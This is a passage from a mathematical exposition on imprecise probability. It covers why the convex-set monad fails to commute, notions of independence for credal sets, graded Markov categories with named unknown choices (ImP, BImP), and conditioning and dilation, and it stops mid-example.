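| 4 | As in 3, but call the result y on tails | renaming | quadrilateral |
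| 5 | As in 4, but each branch draws both x and y | deletion, in reverse | quadrilateral |
| 6 | Toss z; draw x; draw y; on heads return r if x, else g; on tails return r if y, else b | hoisting | quadrilateral |
| 7 | Draw x; draw y; toss z; continue as in 6 | reordering | quadrilateral |

Any model that satisfies the three rules must give programs 1 and 7 the same meaning. The monad of convex sets gives them different meanings because it violates the reordering rule used in the first step. When the draw comes after the toss, its result may depend on the coin. The last step also reorders the program, but this doesn't change its meaning, because x matters only on heads and y only on tails, so the chooser gains no advantage from seeing the coin first.

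### Why the two kinds of choice collapse into one

The conflict is not peculiar to convex sets. Define x ⊕ y as "draw; return x if true, else y", and x +_½ y in the same way with a fair coin. Deletion then makes both operations idempotent, and reordering becomes the *interchange law*

(s ⊕ t) +_½ (u ⊕ v) = (s +_½ u) ⊕ (t +_½ v).

The coin comes before the draw on the left and after it on the right. Hoisting needs no separate equation because it follows from treating a choice as an operation on results.

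Both operations are also symmetric, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" changes neither a fair coin nor an urn of unknown contents. But then they are the same operation:

| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| x ⊕ y | |
| (x ⊕ y) +_½ (x ⊕ y) | +_½ is idempotent |
| (x ⊕ y) +_½ (y ⊕ x) | ⊕ is symmetric |
| (x +_½ y) ⊕ (y +_½ x) | interchange |
| (x +_½ y) ⊕ (x +_½ y) | +_½ is symmetric |
| x +_½ y | ⊕ is idempotent |

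nLab's *Eckmann-Hilton argument* presents this as a variation on a classical theorem of algebra, in which two operations that have identity elements and obey the interchange law must coincide. Here idempotence and symmetry replace the identity elements. Different probabilities collapse as well. Tossing a second coin gives (x +_½ y) +_½ y, in which x has probability ¼. If +_½ is the same as ⊕, this equals (x ⊕ y) ⊕ y, which reduces to x ⊕ y and so to x +_½ y. A component that works a quarter of the time would be equal to one that works half the time.

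nLab also puts the result in terms of bits: under the three rules, any two bits that stay the same when we swap true and false are equal. To see why, let p be a fair coin and q an unknown bit, and report whether they agree.

- If p comes first, the report is q when p is true and "not q" when p is false. Both behave like q, so the report behaves like q.
- If q comes first, the same reasoning shows that the report behaves like p.

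Reordering would make the two reports equal, so p would equal q. With convex sets, each half of the argument is correct but the reordering is not, because a guess made before a fair toss is right with probability exactly ½, while a guess made after it may be right with any probability.

Giving up symmetry does not save the running example. Idempotence of +_½ and interchange already give the opposite distributive equation,

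x ⊕ (y +_½ z) = (x +_½ x) ⊕ (y +_½ z) = (x ⊕ y) +_½ (x ⊕ z).

With r, g and b for x, y and z, the left side is the segment and the right side is the quadrilateral. Adding this equation to the laws of convex semilattices also blurs known probabilities. Write c for x +_½ y. Then

c = c ⊕ (x +_½ y) = (c ⊕ x) +_½ (c ⊕ y) = (x +_½ (x ⊕ y)) +_½ ((x ⊕ y) +_½ y).

In the last expression, x has a probability anywhere from ¼ to ¾, so a fair coin would equal a coin with an unknown bias in that range.

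### A disputed lemma and the ways out

The monad of convex sets is therefore not commutative. nLab gives a counterexample that corresponds to the shared urn with the colours assigned differently. Suppose "true" gives red on heads and blue on tails, while "false" gives green on heads and red on tails. If the draw comes first, the possible distributions form the segment from ½r + ½b to ½r + ½g, which is the other diagonal of the quadrilateral, and red has probability exactly ½. If the toss comes first, the result is the whole quadrilateral, and red may have any probability. Here the order affects the bounds on the probability of a single event, not only on a score that combines two colours.

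Liell-Cock and Staton observe that non-commutativity apparently contradicts a lemma in Jacobs's *Coalgebraic Trace Semantics for Combined Possibilitistic and Probabilistic Systems* (2008). According to Bonchi and colleagues, that paper studies a generalization of the monad. Whatever the lemma's exact setting, the counterexample shows that the monad of convex sets of distributions is not commutative, and checking it only requires comparing two points with four.

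According to a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for mathematicians, no other monad of sets of distributions would be commutative either, because on ordinary sets no commutative affine monad contains both the finite powerset and the distribution monad. So any model has to give something up. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that multisets, indexed valuations and convex sets all lose the interchange law between the two kinds of choice. Convex sets lose only that law, while the other two also lose an idempotent law. Another option is to keep reordering and give up hoisting, which may suit models that need no general if-statement. One can also keep all three rules by naming the unknown choices.

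The probabilistic programming language *noDice* (2026) still uses convex sets to keep its semantics compositional. This works for steps in sequence, but the order of two lines can matter even when neither refers to the other. An optimizer that swaps them may therefore change the bounds.

### Two coins side by side

The same problem appears without any if-statement. Suppose coins A and B each land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. How likely are they to land on the same side?

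Let p be the probability that A lands heads, and let B land heads with probability s if A does and t if A lands tails. The probability of agreement is

p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t).

1. If the coins are independent, s and t are the same number q. The formula becomes ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), which lies between 0.48 and 0.52.
2. If B's bias may depend on A's result, s and t can be any two numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. Both s and 1 − t then lie in that range, and so does their weighted average. The bounds are 0.4 and 0.6.
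3. If we know only how each coin behaves on its own, the joint distribution may be anything that gives each coin a probability of heads in the right range. Two fair coins might always agree or never agree, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

If A goes first, Kleisli composition gives the second answer. If B goes first, A's bias may depend on B's result instead. The bounds on agreement are again 0.4 and 0.6, but the set of joint distributions is different. Take p = 0.4, s = 0.6 and t = 0.4:

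| | B heads | B tails |
|---|---|---|
| A heads | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| A tails | 0.24 | 0.36 |

If B lands tails, the probability that A landed heads is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. When B goes first, this probability must be at least 0.4, so the distribution in the table cannot arise in that order.

In this example, the two orders give the same probability bounds for every event but different bounds on the expected gain from some bets. One such bet wins 6 if A lands heads, loses 4 if A lands tails, and is called off if B lands heads. If B goes first, A has at least a 0.4 chance of heads after B lands tails, so the expected gain is never negative. If A goes first, the distribution in the table gives an expected gain of 6 × 0.16 − 4 × 0.36 = −0.48.

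This rules out any parallel composition that fits with running steps in sequence. If such a composition existed, it would give some set A ⊗ B for the two coins. In a diagram, the coins are two boxes with no wire between them, so we can slide either box earlier without changing the result. Once A has landed, placing B beside it can only pair A's known outcome with B's possible distributions. A ⊗ B would therefore have to equal both the "A first" set, by sliding A earlier, and the "B first" set, by sliding B earlier, but these sets differ.

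Defining parallel composition to be symmetric does not help, because the result still differs from tossing the coins in sequence. If the definition requires independence, the coins agree with probability at most 0.52 in parallel but up to 0.6 in sequence. If it allows any joint distribution, the results differ even for two coins known to be fair, which agree with probability exactly ½ in sequence but can agree with any probability in parallel.

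### Notions of independence for credal sets

Researchers in imprecise probability treat the choice among these answers as a modelling question, since each answer is right for some physical arrangement. *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) illustrates this with two urns of ten balls each. One holds 5 red, 2 white and 3 of unknown colour, so red has probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The other holds 3 red, 3 white and 4 of unknown colour, so red has probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone draws a ball from each. The table gives the bounds on the probability that the two balls have the same colour, next to the bounds for the two coins.

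| Notion | Coins agree | Balls match |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Random set independence | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

Couso and colleagues describe a mechanism or a state of knowledge that fits each notion:

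- *Unknown interaction* applies when nothing is known about how the two draws are related. For example, someone may have numbered the balls in each urn and used one random number to pick from both.
- *Random set independence* applies when the draws are independent but the unknown balls are still unpainted. If both draws produce unpainted balls, whoever paints them may coordinate the colours.
- *Epistemic irrelevance* applies when the first ball decides which of two further urns supplies the second. The bounds for both urns are the same, but their contents may differ.
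- *Epistemic independence* requires irrelevance in both directions. Its set contains the joint distributions that both orders allow.
- *Strong independence* applies when the draws are independent and the contents of one urn reveal nothing about the contents of the other.

"Irrelevance" here means that learning the first result leaves an observer's bounds on the probability of the second unchanged, even though the first result may change the second's actual probability. For an ordinary distribution, irrelevance works in both directions and is the same as independence, but for credal sets it can hold in only one direction, as the bet on the coins showed.

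Strong independence is hard to reconcile with convexity, although it looks like the natural generalization of ordinary independence. Suppose the coins are independent and both have bias 0.4 or both have bias 0.6. The average of these two joint distributions gives each coin a ½ chance of heads but gives two heads a probability of (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. So a convex set that contains both distributions also contains one in which the coins are correlated. In *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, Cozman uses the term *strict independence* for the requirement that every member of the set be independent. Strong independence relaxes this by taking the convex hull of a strictly independent set. Cozman considers it the hardest of the main notions to justify because it starts from a non-convex idea and then makes it convex. Cozman's "strong independence" also allows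 known links between the two biases, while Couso and colleagues reserve the term for the largest such set.

Knowing how the two urns or coins are linked can tighten the bounds considerably. If the seven unknown balls in the two urns are all the same colour, the balls match with probability between 0.5 and 0.62. If the two coins have the same unknown bias p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which lies between 0.5 and 0.52. Couso and colleagues call the second situation *repetition independence*, and they point out that it can matter here whether each separate set is convex. If the shared bias is known to be either 0.4 or 0.6, the coins agree with probability exactly 0.52. Replacing these two values with the interval between them reduces the lower bound to 0.5, because both coins could then be fair.

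Couso and colleagues disagreed about which notion of independence to use when no random mechanism is known. Walley preferred epistemic independence or irrelevance, which need no assumptions about mechanisms. Couso and Moral thought strong independence was justified if the two procedures were causally unrelated. For a safety bound, assuming independence without justification is riskier than failing to assume it when it holds. If "agreement" means that two redundant sensors fail to contradict each other, assuming strong independence caps the probability of agreement at 0.52, when it could be 0.6 or even 1.

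In a *credal network*, the modeller states part of this information in a graph. An ordinary Bayesian network has an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, and a distribution for each variable given the variables that influence it. A credal network replaces these distributions with credal sets. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) uses *complete independence*, under which the model consists of every Bayesian network whose distributions lie in the given sets. If the graph has no arrow between the coins, each has one bias, and the bounds on agreement are 0.48 and 0.52. An arrow from A to B allows B a different bias after each result of A, so the bounds widen to 0.4 and 0.6 even if B's bias has the same range, 0.4 to 0.6, after either result. In an ordinary Bayesian network, an arrow makes no difference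 if B has the same distribution after either result.

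## Naming the unknown choices: graded monads and Markov categories

The rules for reordering, deleting and hoisting steps turn the segment into the quadrilateral because draws written in separate branches may use the same urn or different ones. Liell-Cock and Staton keep all three rules and remove the ambiguity by naming each unknown choice. The command draw(a₁) takes a ball marked "true" or "false" from urn a₁. In the coin example, both branches use a₁ if they share one choice, while one uses a₁ and the other a₂ if the choices are separate.

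### From assignments to distributions

Let A be a finite set of names. An *assignment* makes each name in A true or false, so k names have 2ᵏ assignments. A computation that uses the names in A and returns a result in X is a function from assignments to distributions on X, so fixing the assignment leaves only probabilistic choice.

We can write such a function as a matrix with one column for each assignment. In the coin example, "true" means red, and "false" means green on heads and blue on tails. With one shared choice, the matrix has two columns:

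| | a₁ true | a₁ false |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| green | 0 | ½ |
| blue | 0 | ½ |

With a₁ on heads and a₂ on tails, it has four:

| | both true | only a₁ true | only a₂ true | neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| blue | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Nobody knows how likely each assignment is. To recover a convex set from a matrix t, we therefore allow every distribution p over the assignments s and collect the averages:

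{ Σ p(s)·t(s) : p is a distribution over assignments }.

This is the convex hull of the columns. The first matrix gives the segment from r to ½g + ½b, and the second gives the quadrilateral.

For a fixed set of names, all three rules hold because they hold for distributions. For example, reordering two independent steps doesn't change the distribution for any assignment, so it doesn't change the function as a whole. The order of the draw and the toss no longer matters because the assignment already exists when the program starts. Programmers call this construction a *reader* monad because a computation can read the assignment but cannot change it.

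### Keeping urns apart

Two engineers working separately may both use the name a₁ for unrelated unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton prevent such clashes by labelling every computation with its set of names, called its *grade*, which turns the reader monad into a graded monad. If one step uses the names A and the next uses the names B, the composite uses the disjoint union A ⊎ B, which keeps the two sets separate even if a name appears in both. Running two computations in parallel combines their names in the same way.

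The two branches of an if-statement, however, have the same grade, so they can refer to the same urn. Each draw happens only once, so a program that needs the result twice has to store it in a variable. This also rules out learning about an urn's contents by drawing from it repeatedly.

Names also give two coins a well-defined joint result. For the coins whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, let a₁ name the choice between these two extremes for coin A, and let a₂ name the choice for coin B. The result is the convex set for strong independence, whichever coin goes first. If B's bias may depend on A's result, the modeller can use one name for B after heads and another after tails, which gives the same set as composing convex sets with A first.

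### Markov categories and their graded version

Liell-Cock and Staton state the rules for programs in terms of a *Markov category*, an abstract setting for uncertain processes. It has a collection of types and, for any types X and Y, a set of processes from X to Y, with the following structure:

- Processes compose in sequence, written g ∘ f, and in parallel, written f ⊗ g.
- For every type X, exactly one process from X discards its input and returns nothing. Running a process and discarding its result is therefore the same as discarding its input.
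- Every type X has a process that copies a value, and the two copies are interchangeable.

The standard example for finite probability is *FinStoch*. Its types are finite sets, and a process from X to Y is a *stochastic matrix*, whose column for each x in X is a distribution on Y. Sequential composition is matrix multiplication, and parallel composition multiplies the probabilities of the two results.

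A process is *deterministic* if copying its result is the same as running it twice, which is not true of a coin toss.

The structure so far gives the reordering and deletion rules, but hoisting also needs a way to distinguish cases. A *distributive* Markov category has a type X + Y, whose values come either from X or from Y, and a process from X + Y amounts to one process from X and one from Y. The laws of such a category express exactly the requirements that Liell-Cock and Staton place on a language.

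In a *graded* Markov category, every process has a grade. Composing a process of grade γ with one of grade ε, in sequence or in parallel, gives a process of grade γ ⊗ ε. Certain maps between grades, called *regradings*, convert a process of one grade into a process of another. Some laws hold only up to a regrading, because the same names may appear in a different order on the two sides. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a convention for combining grades that makes these reorderings trivial as long as the names are distinct.

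### The category ImP

The graded Markov category *ImP* (for "imprecise probability") has finite sets as its types. A process from X to Y at grade γ is a stochastic matrix from γ ⊗ X to Y, where γ ⊗ X is the set of pairs (i, x) of an outcome i of the unknown choices and an ordinary input x. Each pair's column in the matrix is a distribution on Y. For k names, γ is the set of their 2ᵏ assignments, but ImP allows any finite non-empty set as a grade.

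To compose f, from X to Y at grade γ, with g, from Y to Z at grade ε, we use

(g ∘ f)(z | i, j, x) = Σ g(z | j, y)·f(y | i, x),

where the sum runs over the intermediate results y. The second step's unknown choice j is the same for every y. When convex sets compose, the choice may differ from one y to the next.

A known chance has a grade with a single element because it involves no unknown choice. A fair coin is therefore a single column with ½ in both entries. The command draw(a₁) returns the value of a₁, so it is the 2 × 2 identity matrix at the two-element grade for a₁.

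We can now derive the two matrices of the coin example. On heads, the columns for true and false are r and g. On tails, they are r and b. With one shared name, the coin averages matching columns:

½(r, g) + ½(r, b) = (r, ½g + ½b).

With two names, we first have to give both branches the same grade. The heads branch doesn't depend on a₂ and the tails branch doesn't depend on a₁, so each repeats its columns. In the table's order, heads has (r, r, g, g) and tails has (r, b, r, b). Averaging these entry by entry gives the table's four columns, (r, ½r + ½b, ½r + ½g, ½g + ½b).

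### Regrading

Giving a branch an extra, unused name is one kind of regrading. In general, a regrading from γ to a new grade δ assigns each element of δ a distribution on γ, and the new column for that element is the average of the old columns weighted by that distribution. ImP allows a regrading only if, for every i in γ, some element of δ gives i with certainty. The new columns then include all the old ones, and the rest are averages of them, so the convex set stays the same.

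Under this condition, an engineer can rename or reorder the unknown choices, add an unused one, swap "true" and "false" for one of them, or add a column that mixes existing columns. The engineer cannot treat two urns as one. For example, suppose a single name a replaces the pair a₁, a₂, with both true when a is true and both false when a is false. No value of a gives "a₁ true, a₂ false", so this replacement is not a regrading. Allowing it would keep only the first and last columns of the second matrix and turn the quadrilateral into the segment, which would hide possible outcomes.

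Liell-Cock and Staton prove that two *closed* programs (programs without inputs) have the same convex set exactly when regradings connect them. Each closed program is a regrading of the matrix whose columns are the corners of its set. For instance, a program with the columns r, ½g + ½b and ½r + ¼g + ¼b has the same set as the one with a single shared choice, because its third column is the average of the other two. An engineer can therefore drop the names once a model needs no further composition.

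### Why symmetry no longer causes a collapse

Each name has its own choice operation. Write x ⊕ₐ y for the program that draws from urn a and continues as x on "true" and as y on "false". The interchange law then holds whenever both sides use the same name:

(s ⊕ₐ t) +_½ (u ⊕ₐ v) = (s +_½ u) ⊕ₐ (t +_½ v).

Without names, this law together with idempotence and symmetry forced ⊕ and +_½ to be the same operation. Idempotence still holds in ImP, but symmetry needs a correction:

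x ⊕ₐ y = c(y ⊕ₐ x),

where c is the regrading that swaps the two values of a. As matrices, x ⊕ₐ y has the columns (x, y) and y ⊕ₐ x has the columns (y, x). They have the same convex set, but they respond differently to the same ball.

The earlier derivation replaced (x ⊕ y) +_½ (x ⊕ y) by (x ⊕ y) +_½ (y ⊕ x). With names this step changes the result:

| Program | a true | a false |
|---|---|---|
| (x ⊕ₐ y) +_½ (x ⊕ₐ y) | x | y |
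| (x ⊕ₐ y) +_½ (y ⊕ₐ x) | ½x + ½y | ½x + ½y |

The first program is an unknown choice and the second is a fair coin. To use symmetry correctly, we would have to keep c in the second branch. The two branches would then read the ball in opposite ways, so the interchange law would not apply.

The running example also comes out as it should. The interchange law gives

r ⊕ₐ₁ (g +_½ b) = (r ⊕ₐ₁ g) +_½ (r ⊕ₐ₁ b),

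where both sides have one shared choice and denote the segment. Changing the last name to a₂ gives the quadrilateral, and none of the laws makes the two programs equal.

### Composing with names gives smaller sets

Let R be the map that forgets names. For a process f and an input x, R(f)(x) is the convex hull of the columns of f for x. Forgetting names before composing need not give the same result as forgetting them afterwards. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that it can only make the set larger:

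R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f).

On the right, ∘ is the usual composition of convex sets. A map that satisfies this inclusion and preserves processes that do nothing is an *op-lax functor*.

The proof compares g ∘ f with a second way of composing the same steps:

1. In g ∘ f, one value j settles the unknown choice in the second step, whatever the intermediate result y.
2. In the other composite, g ∗ f, a plan φ settles it. The plan selects a value φ(y) for each y, so the grade contains every such plan.
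3. A plan may select the same j for every y. Each column of g ∘ f is therefore also a column of g ∗ f, so the convex hull of the first lies inside that of the second.
4. The convex hull of g ∗ f is exactly R(g) ∘ R(f), because composition of convex sets chooses a distribution separately for each y.

In the coin example, a single choice has two values but there are four plans, one for each corner of the quadrilateral. The gap can be much larger. If the first step has ten possible results and the second step's unknown choice has four values, naming the choice multiplies the number of columns by 4, while using plans multiplies it by 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

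The sets are equal if the first step involves no chance. Each setting of its unknown choices then leads to a single y, so only the value a plan selects for that y matters. The sets are also equal if the second step contains no unknown choice.

The difference can be as large as possible even for very small programs. Suppose two steps, P and Q, each receive a bit z. P ignores z and returns the value of a, while Q returns a if z is true and the opposite of a if z is false. For each z, either step may return "true" with any probability from 0 to 1, so R(P) = R(Q). If z is a fair coin, the probability of "true" still ranges from 0 to 1 after P, but it is exactly ½ after Q. Convex sets give the range from 0 to 1 in both cases. No rule that uses only R(P) and R(Q) could give the right answer for both, so the inclusion cannot be an equality in general.

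The smaller set gives tighter bounds, but they are correct only if the names match how the choices are actually made. If an opponent sees the intermediate result before choosing, the single value j cannot represent all of the opponent's options. The modeller then needs a separate name for each intermediate result. The resulting program is g ∗ f, so ImP can also express everything that composition of convex sets would allow.

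### What "maximal" means

Names make ImP distinguish programs that have the same convex set, such as x ⊕ₐ y and y ⊕ₐ x. One might hope to add equations that remove some of these distinctions. The second theorem of Liell-Cock and Staton rules this out under three conditions:

- The new theory is a graded distributive Markov category with the same grades and regradings.
- The translation from ImP into it preserves sequencing, parallel composition, copying and case distinctions.
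- Every closed program still has a convex set, and it is the same one as in ImP.

Any such theory keeps all distinct processes of ImP distinct.

The proof turns a difference between columns into a difference between convex sets. Suppose the new theory equates f and f′, which have the same m columns' worth of unknown choices. It is enough to consider closed programs, because a process with several possible inputs consists of one closed program for each. Build a test program that tosses a fair coin. On heads it runs f, and on tails it reports which i in the grade holds, using m new outcomes e₁, …, eₘ. Its columns are

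½f(i) + ½eᵢ.

Only column i gives eᵢ a positive probability, so no column is an average of the others, and all m columns are corners of the convex set. The new theory preserves composition, so it must also equate this program with the one obtained by replacing f with f′. The two programs then have the same convex set and therefore the same corners. In both, the corner for i is the only one that gives eᵢ a positive probability, so ½f(i) = ½f′(i) for every i, and f = f′.

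We can apply this test to draw(a) and to the program that returns the opposite of draw(a). The test gives 1 point on heads if the program returns "true", and 1 point on tails if the ball was "false". The expected score for draw(a) is exactly ½ whichever ball was drawn. For the opposite program, it is 0 if the ball is "true" and 1 if it is "false". Equating the two programs would therefore give the same test two incompatible sets of bounds.

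The theorem concerns equations, so it does not imply that ImP gives the tightest bounds a modeller could justify. If an engineer knows that a₁ and a₂ are never both true, a grade with three elements can express this. It removes the column r from the version of the coin example with separate choices, and the highest probability of red falls from 1 to ½. The theorem also does not rule out models that do not arise from ImP by adding equations. Liell-Cock and Staton leave open how far their results depend on which regradings one permits.

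One can add equations by giving up a rule, and P and Q show what happens. Liell-Cock and Staton describe two ways to ignore names in programs with inputs:

- *Choose a regrading separately for each input.* This equates P and Q, since for each z we can swap the values of a or leave them alone. It leads to the convex-set monad, which violates reordering.
- *Require one regrading that works for all inputs.* This keeps P and Q apart but equates draw(a) with its opposite, since neither has an input. P and Q, however, are if-statements on z with the same first branch, and their second branches are draw(a) and its opposite. Equal branches therefore give unequal if-statements, and hoisting fails.

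### Graded string diagrams

With ten names a matrix has at least 1,024 columns, so it helps to be able to prove two programs equal without writing out their matrices. *String Diagrams for Graded Monoidal Theories, with an Application to Imprecise Probability* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) provides a graphical method for this. A *string diagram* shows each process as a box, with input wires on the left and output wires on the right. Sarkis and Zanasi add *grading wires*, which enter a box from below and carry its unknown choices. Attaching another diagram to these wires regrades the process. Any reasonable deformation of the drawing leaves the process unchanged.

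Their method covers any category that comes from the *Para construction*. Given ordinary processes and a collection of grades, this construction defines a process from X to Y with grade a as an ordinary process that takes a and X as inputs and outputs Y. The grade is an extra input, written separately from X. ImP is an example in which the ordinary processes are stochastic matrices.

Sarkis and Zanasi prove that complete equations for the ordinary processes and for the grades, enough to prove every true equality, yield complete equations for the graded processes. The recipe is short:

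1. Keep all the equations for ordinary processes.
2. Add one new box, which turns a grading wire into ordinary output wires.
3. For each basic regrading, add an equation that moves it through the new box, where it becomes an ordinary process.

This is enough because the equations let us move all regradings in any graded diagram through the new boxes and then pull these boxes to the far left, leaving an ordinary process that receives the unknown choices as inputs. Two graded diagrams are equal exactly when these ordinary processes are equal, and the original equations are already enough to prove that the processes are equal.

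The recipe does not yet apply to ImP itself, because nobody has found complete equations for FinStoch with this form of parallel composition. Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz, Silva and Zanasi found such equations in 2024 for the case in which every wire carries a bit. Their boxes copy a bit, discard it, negate it, combine two bits with "and", or produce a bit that is true with probability p. Sarkis and Zanasi therefore define a binary variant, *BImP*. A process with n input bits, m output bits and grade a is a stochastic matrix with 2ᵐ rows and 2ᵃ⁺ⁿ columns. The matrix splits into 2ᵃ blocks, one for each assignment of values to the unknown bits.

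The complete set of equations for BImP consists of the equations for bits and two more. Under the first, drawing an unknown bit and discarding it is the same as not drawing it. Under the second, swapping two unknown bits is the same as swapping their grading wires. Encoding three colours takes two bits, which leaves one of the four codes unused.

BImP has fewer regradings than ImP. Its regradings can reorder the unknown bits or add unused ones, but they cannot swap "true" and "false". A program that always returns true for one value of the unknown bit and flips a fair coin for the other therefore differs from the program with the two cases reversed, even up to regrading.

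Sarkis and Zanasi use BImP to interpret a small programming language, which they later extend with observations. Without observations, the reordering and deletion rules hold up to regrading, but hoisting fails. The language's if-statement runs both branches in parallel, and a selector then keeps one result. If each branch draws an unknown bit, the program has two grading wires, whereas a program that draws one bit before the if-statement has only one. Random steps cause a similar mismatch, because copying one coin toss is not the same as tossing twice.

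Draws written in separate branches therefore always come from two different urns, so the coin example gives the quadrilateral. To get the segment, the programmer has to draw before the if-statement and use the stored result in both branches. A compiler that hoisted the two draws into one would replace the quadrilateral with the segment, so a bound that holds for the new program could fail for the original.

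The underlying reason is that BImP lacks the sum type X + Y. A type of n bits has 2ⁿ values, but the sum of a one-bit type and a two-bit type would have 2 + 4 = 6 values, which is not a power of two. Sarkis and Zanasi propose combining grading wires with existing graphical languages for case distinctions.

### Loops and infinite outcome spaces

Liell-Cock and Staton restrict their language to finite sets of outcomes and programs without loops or recursion. Every convex set in ImP is the hull of finitely many columns, so it has finitely many corners. Programs with loops can require convex sets with infinitely many corners, even when there are only three outcomes.

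For example, suppose a machine starts out working. In each round, a working machine degrades with probability ½ and a degraded one fails with probability ½. Before each round, a fresh unknown choice determines whether an inspector stops the process. After n rounds, the distribution is

2⁻ⁿ·working + n·2⁻ⁿ·degraded + (1 − (n + 1)·2⁻ⁿ)·failed.

For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, … these points lie on a curve that always bends the same way, so none of them is an average of the others. The convex set therefore has infinitely many corners, and no finite matrix can represent it.

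Infinitely many possible biases cause the same problem. Suppose a coin has a fixed unknown bias anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The two extreme values are enough to model a single toss, but with two tosses, each bias gives a different corner of the set of joint distributions. A model in which one name stands for a choice between 0.4 and 0.6 omits the biases in between, so it misses the true lower bound on the probability that the two tosses agree, as with two coins that share a bias. Adding more values to the grade improves the approximation but never includes every bias.

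Several theories of mixed choice, including Goubault-Larrecq's continuous previsions, already handle infinite outcome spaces, but without naming the choices. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest revisiting these theories with named choices. They also point to a framework by Stein and Samuelson that combines unknown quantities with Gaussian distributions. Sarkis and Zanasi plan to add grading wires to a graphical language for Gaussian processes.

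The 2026 work on named choices has not removed these restrictions so far. Liell-Cock and Staton turned the graded monad into a Haskell language that records the unknown choices in a program's type. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) uses closed convex sets of distributions on general measurable spaces to describe imprecise probability for *Moore machines*, whose output depends only on their current state. It cites the graded monad as a way to recover part of the parallel composition that such sets lack.

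## Conditioning an imprecise model on observations

All the bounds so far apply before any observation is made. An operator usually makes observations, such as sensor readings, and wants bounds that take them into account. For a single distribution p and an event B with p(B) > 0, Bayes' rule gives p(A | B) = p(A and B)/p(B). When a model also contains unknown choices, there is more than one way to extend this rule, and each suits a different question.

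### The generalised Bayes rule

The *generalised Bayes rule* applies Bayes' rule to each member of a credal set K separately:

K | B = { p(· | B) : p ∈ K and p(B) > 0 }.

The rule discards members that give B probability zero, because the observation has refuted them. Some authors use it only when every member gives B positive probability.

The machine is worn with a probability w between 0.2 and 0.4. It is certain to keep running if it is sound, and keeps running with probability ½ if it is worn. If we see it running, the probability that it is worn becomes (w/2)/(1 − w/2), which lies between 0.11 and 0.25. Here the observation lowers both bounds and narrows the range.

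To condition K on B, we only need to condition its corners. If p is the weighted average λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, then p(· | B) is a weighted average of p₁(· | B) and p₂(· | B), with weights proportional to λp₁(B) and (1 − λ)p₂(B). Liell-Cock and Staton use this fact in their Haskell language. For each assignment of the named choices, the program computes the probability of the evidence, discards the assignment if that probability is zero, and otherwise rescales the assignment's distribution.

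The rule does not weight the distributions in the set by how probable they made the evidence, so a distribution that assigned the evidence a probability of one in a million stays in the set and can still determine the bounds.

### Dilation

Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin that lands heads with unknown probability q, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both and reports only whether they match.

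| | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| X heads | ½q | ½(1 − q) |
| X tails | ½(1 − q) | ½q |

Each column sums to ½, so each report has probability ½ whatever q is. Given a match, the probability that X landed heads is q, and given a mismatch it is 1 − q. The probability of heads was exactly ½ before the report, but afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever report comes.

This effect is called *dilation*. An observation dilates an event if every possible result lowers the event's lower probability and raises its upper probability. The wide interval is correct here because a match proves that X landed heads if q is 1 and tails if q is 0.

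Dilation can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a person must choose between a ticket that pays 1 if X landed heads and a sure payment of 0.4, and picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. Before the report, the ticket's expected value is 0.5, so the person prefers the ticket. After either report, its minimum expected value is 0, so the person takes the 0.4. The person would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to hear the report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Ramsey and Good's familiar result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

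The loss arises because the worst case is q = 0 after a match and q = 1 after a mismatch. Evaluating each report separately treats q as two unknowns, although the same q applies to both.

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs. For a result B to dilate A, the two must be negatively correlated in some member of the set and positively correlated in another. This is because dilation requires some member to have p(A | B) below the lower probability of A, and so below p(A), which makes the correlation negative. The same argument with the upper probability gives a member with positive correlation. B therefore cannot dilate A if the two are independent in every member. In the example, X is independent of Y, but it is independent of the report only if q = ½.

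The Monty Hall problem contains a milder case of dilation. Before the host opens a door, switching wins with probability exactly ⅔, however the host chooses between doors. Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door and the player picks door 1. Let b be the unknown probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, which leaves the host free to open either door 2 or door 3. Switching wins with probability 1/(1 + b) if the host opens door 3 and 1/(2 − b) if the host opens door 2. Both range from ½ to 1, so the exact ⅔ dilates to the interval [½, 1]. This is harmless because switching is still at least as good as staying.

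Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible remedies, changing the update rule and restricting which credal sets count as reasonable. In the coin example, a rule that favours distributions under which the evidence was likely changes nothing, since every q gives each report probability ½. Restricting q to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 still leaves the probability of X anywhere in that range. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that the phenomenon is not peculiar to sets of probabilities, because a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

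### When the best local choice is the wrong one

Nested upper expectations find a worst case one step at a time, starting from the end. Conditioning breaks this method. *noDice* gives a short program that shows why. It starts with a fair coin:

- On heads, it returns "true" with probability 0.75.
- On tails, an unknown choice selects option A or option B. Under A, an observation succeeds with probability 0.5, and the program independently returns "true" with probability 0.5. Under B, both probabilities are 0.05.

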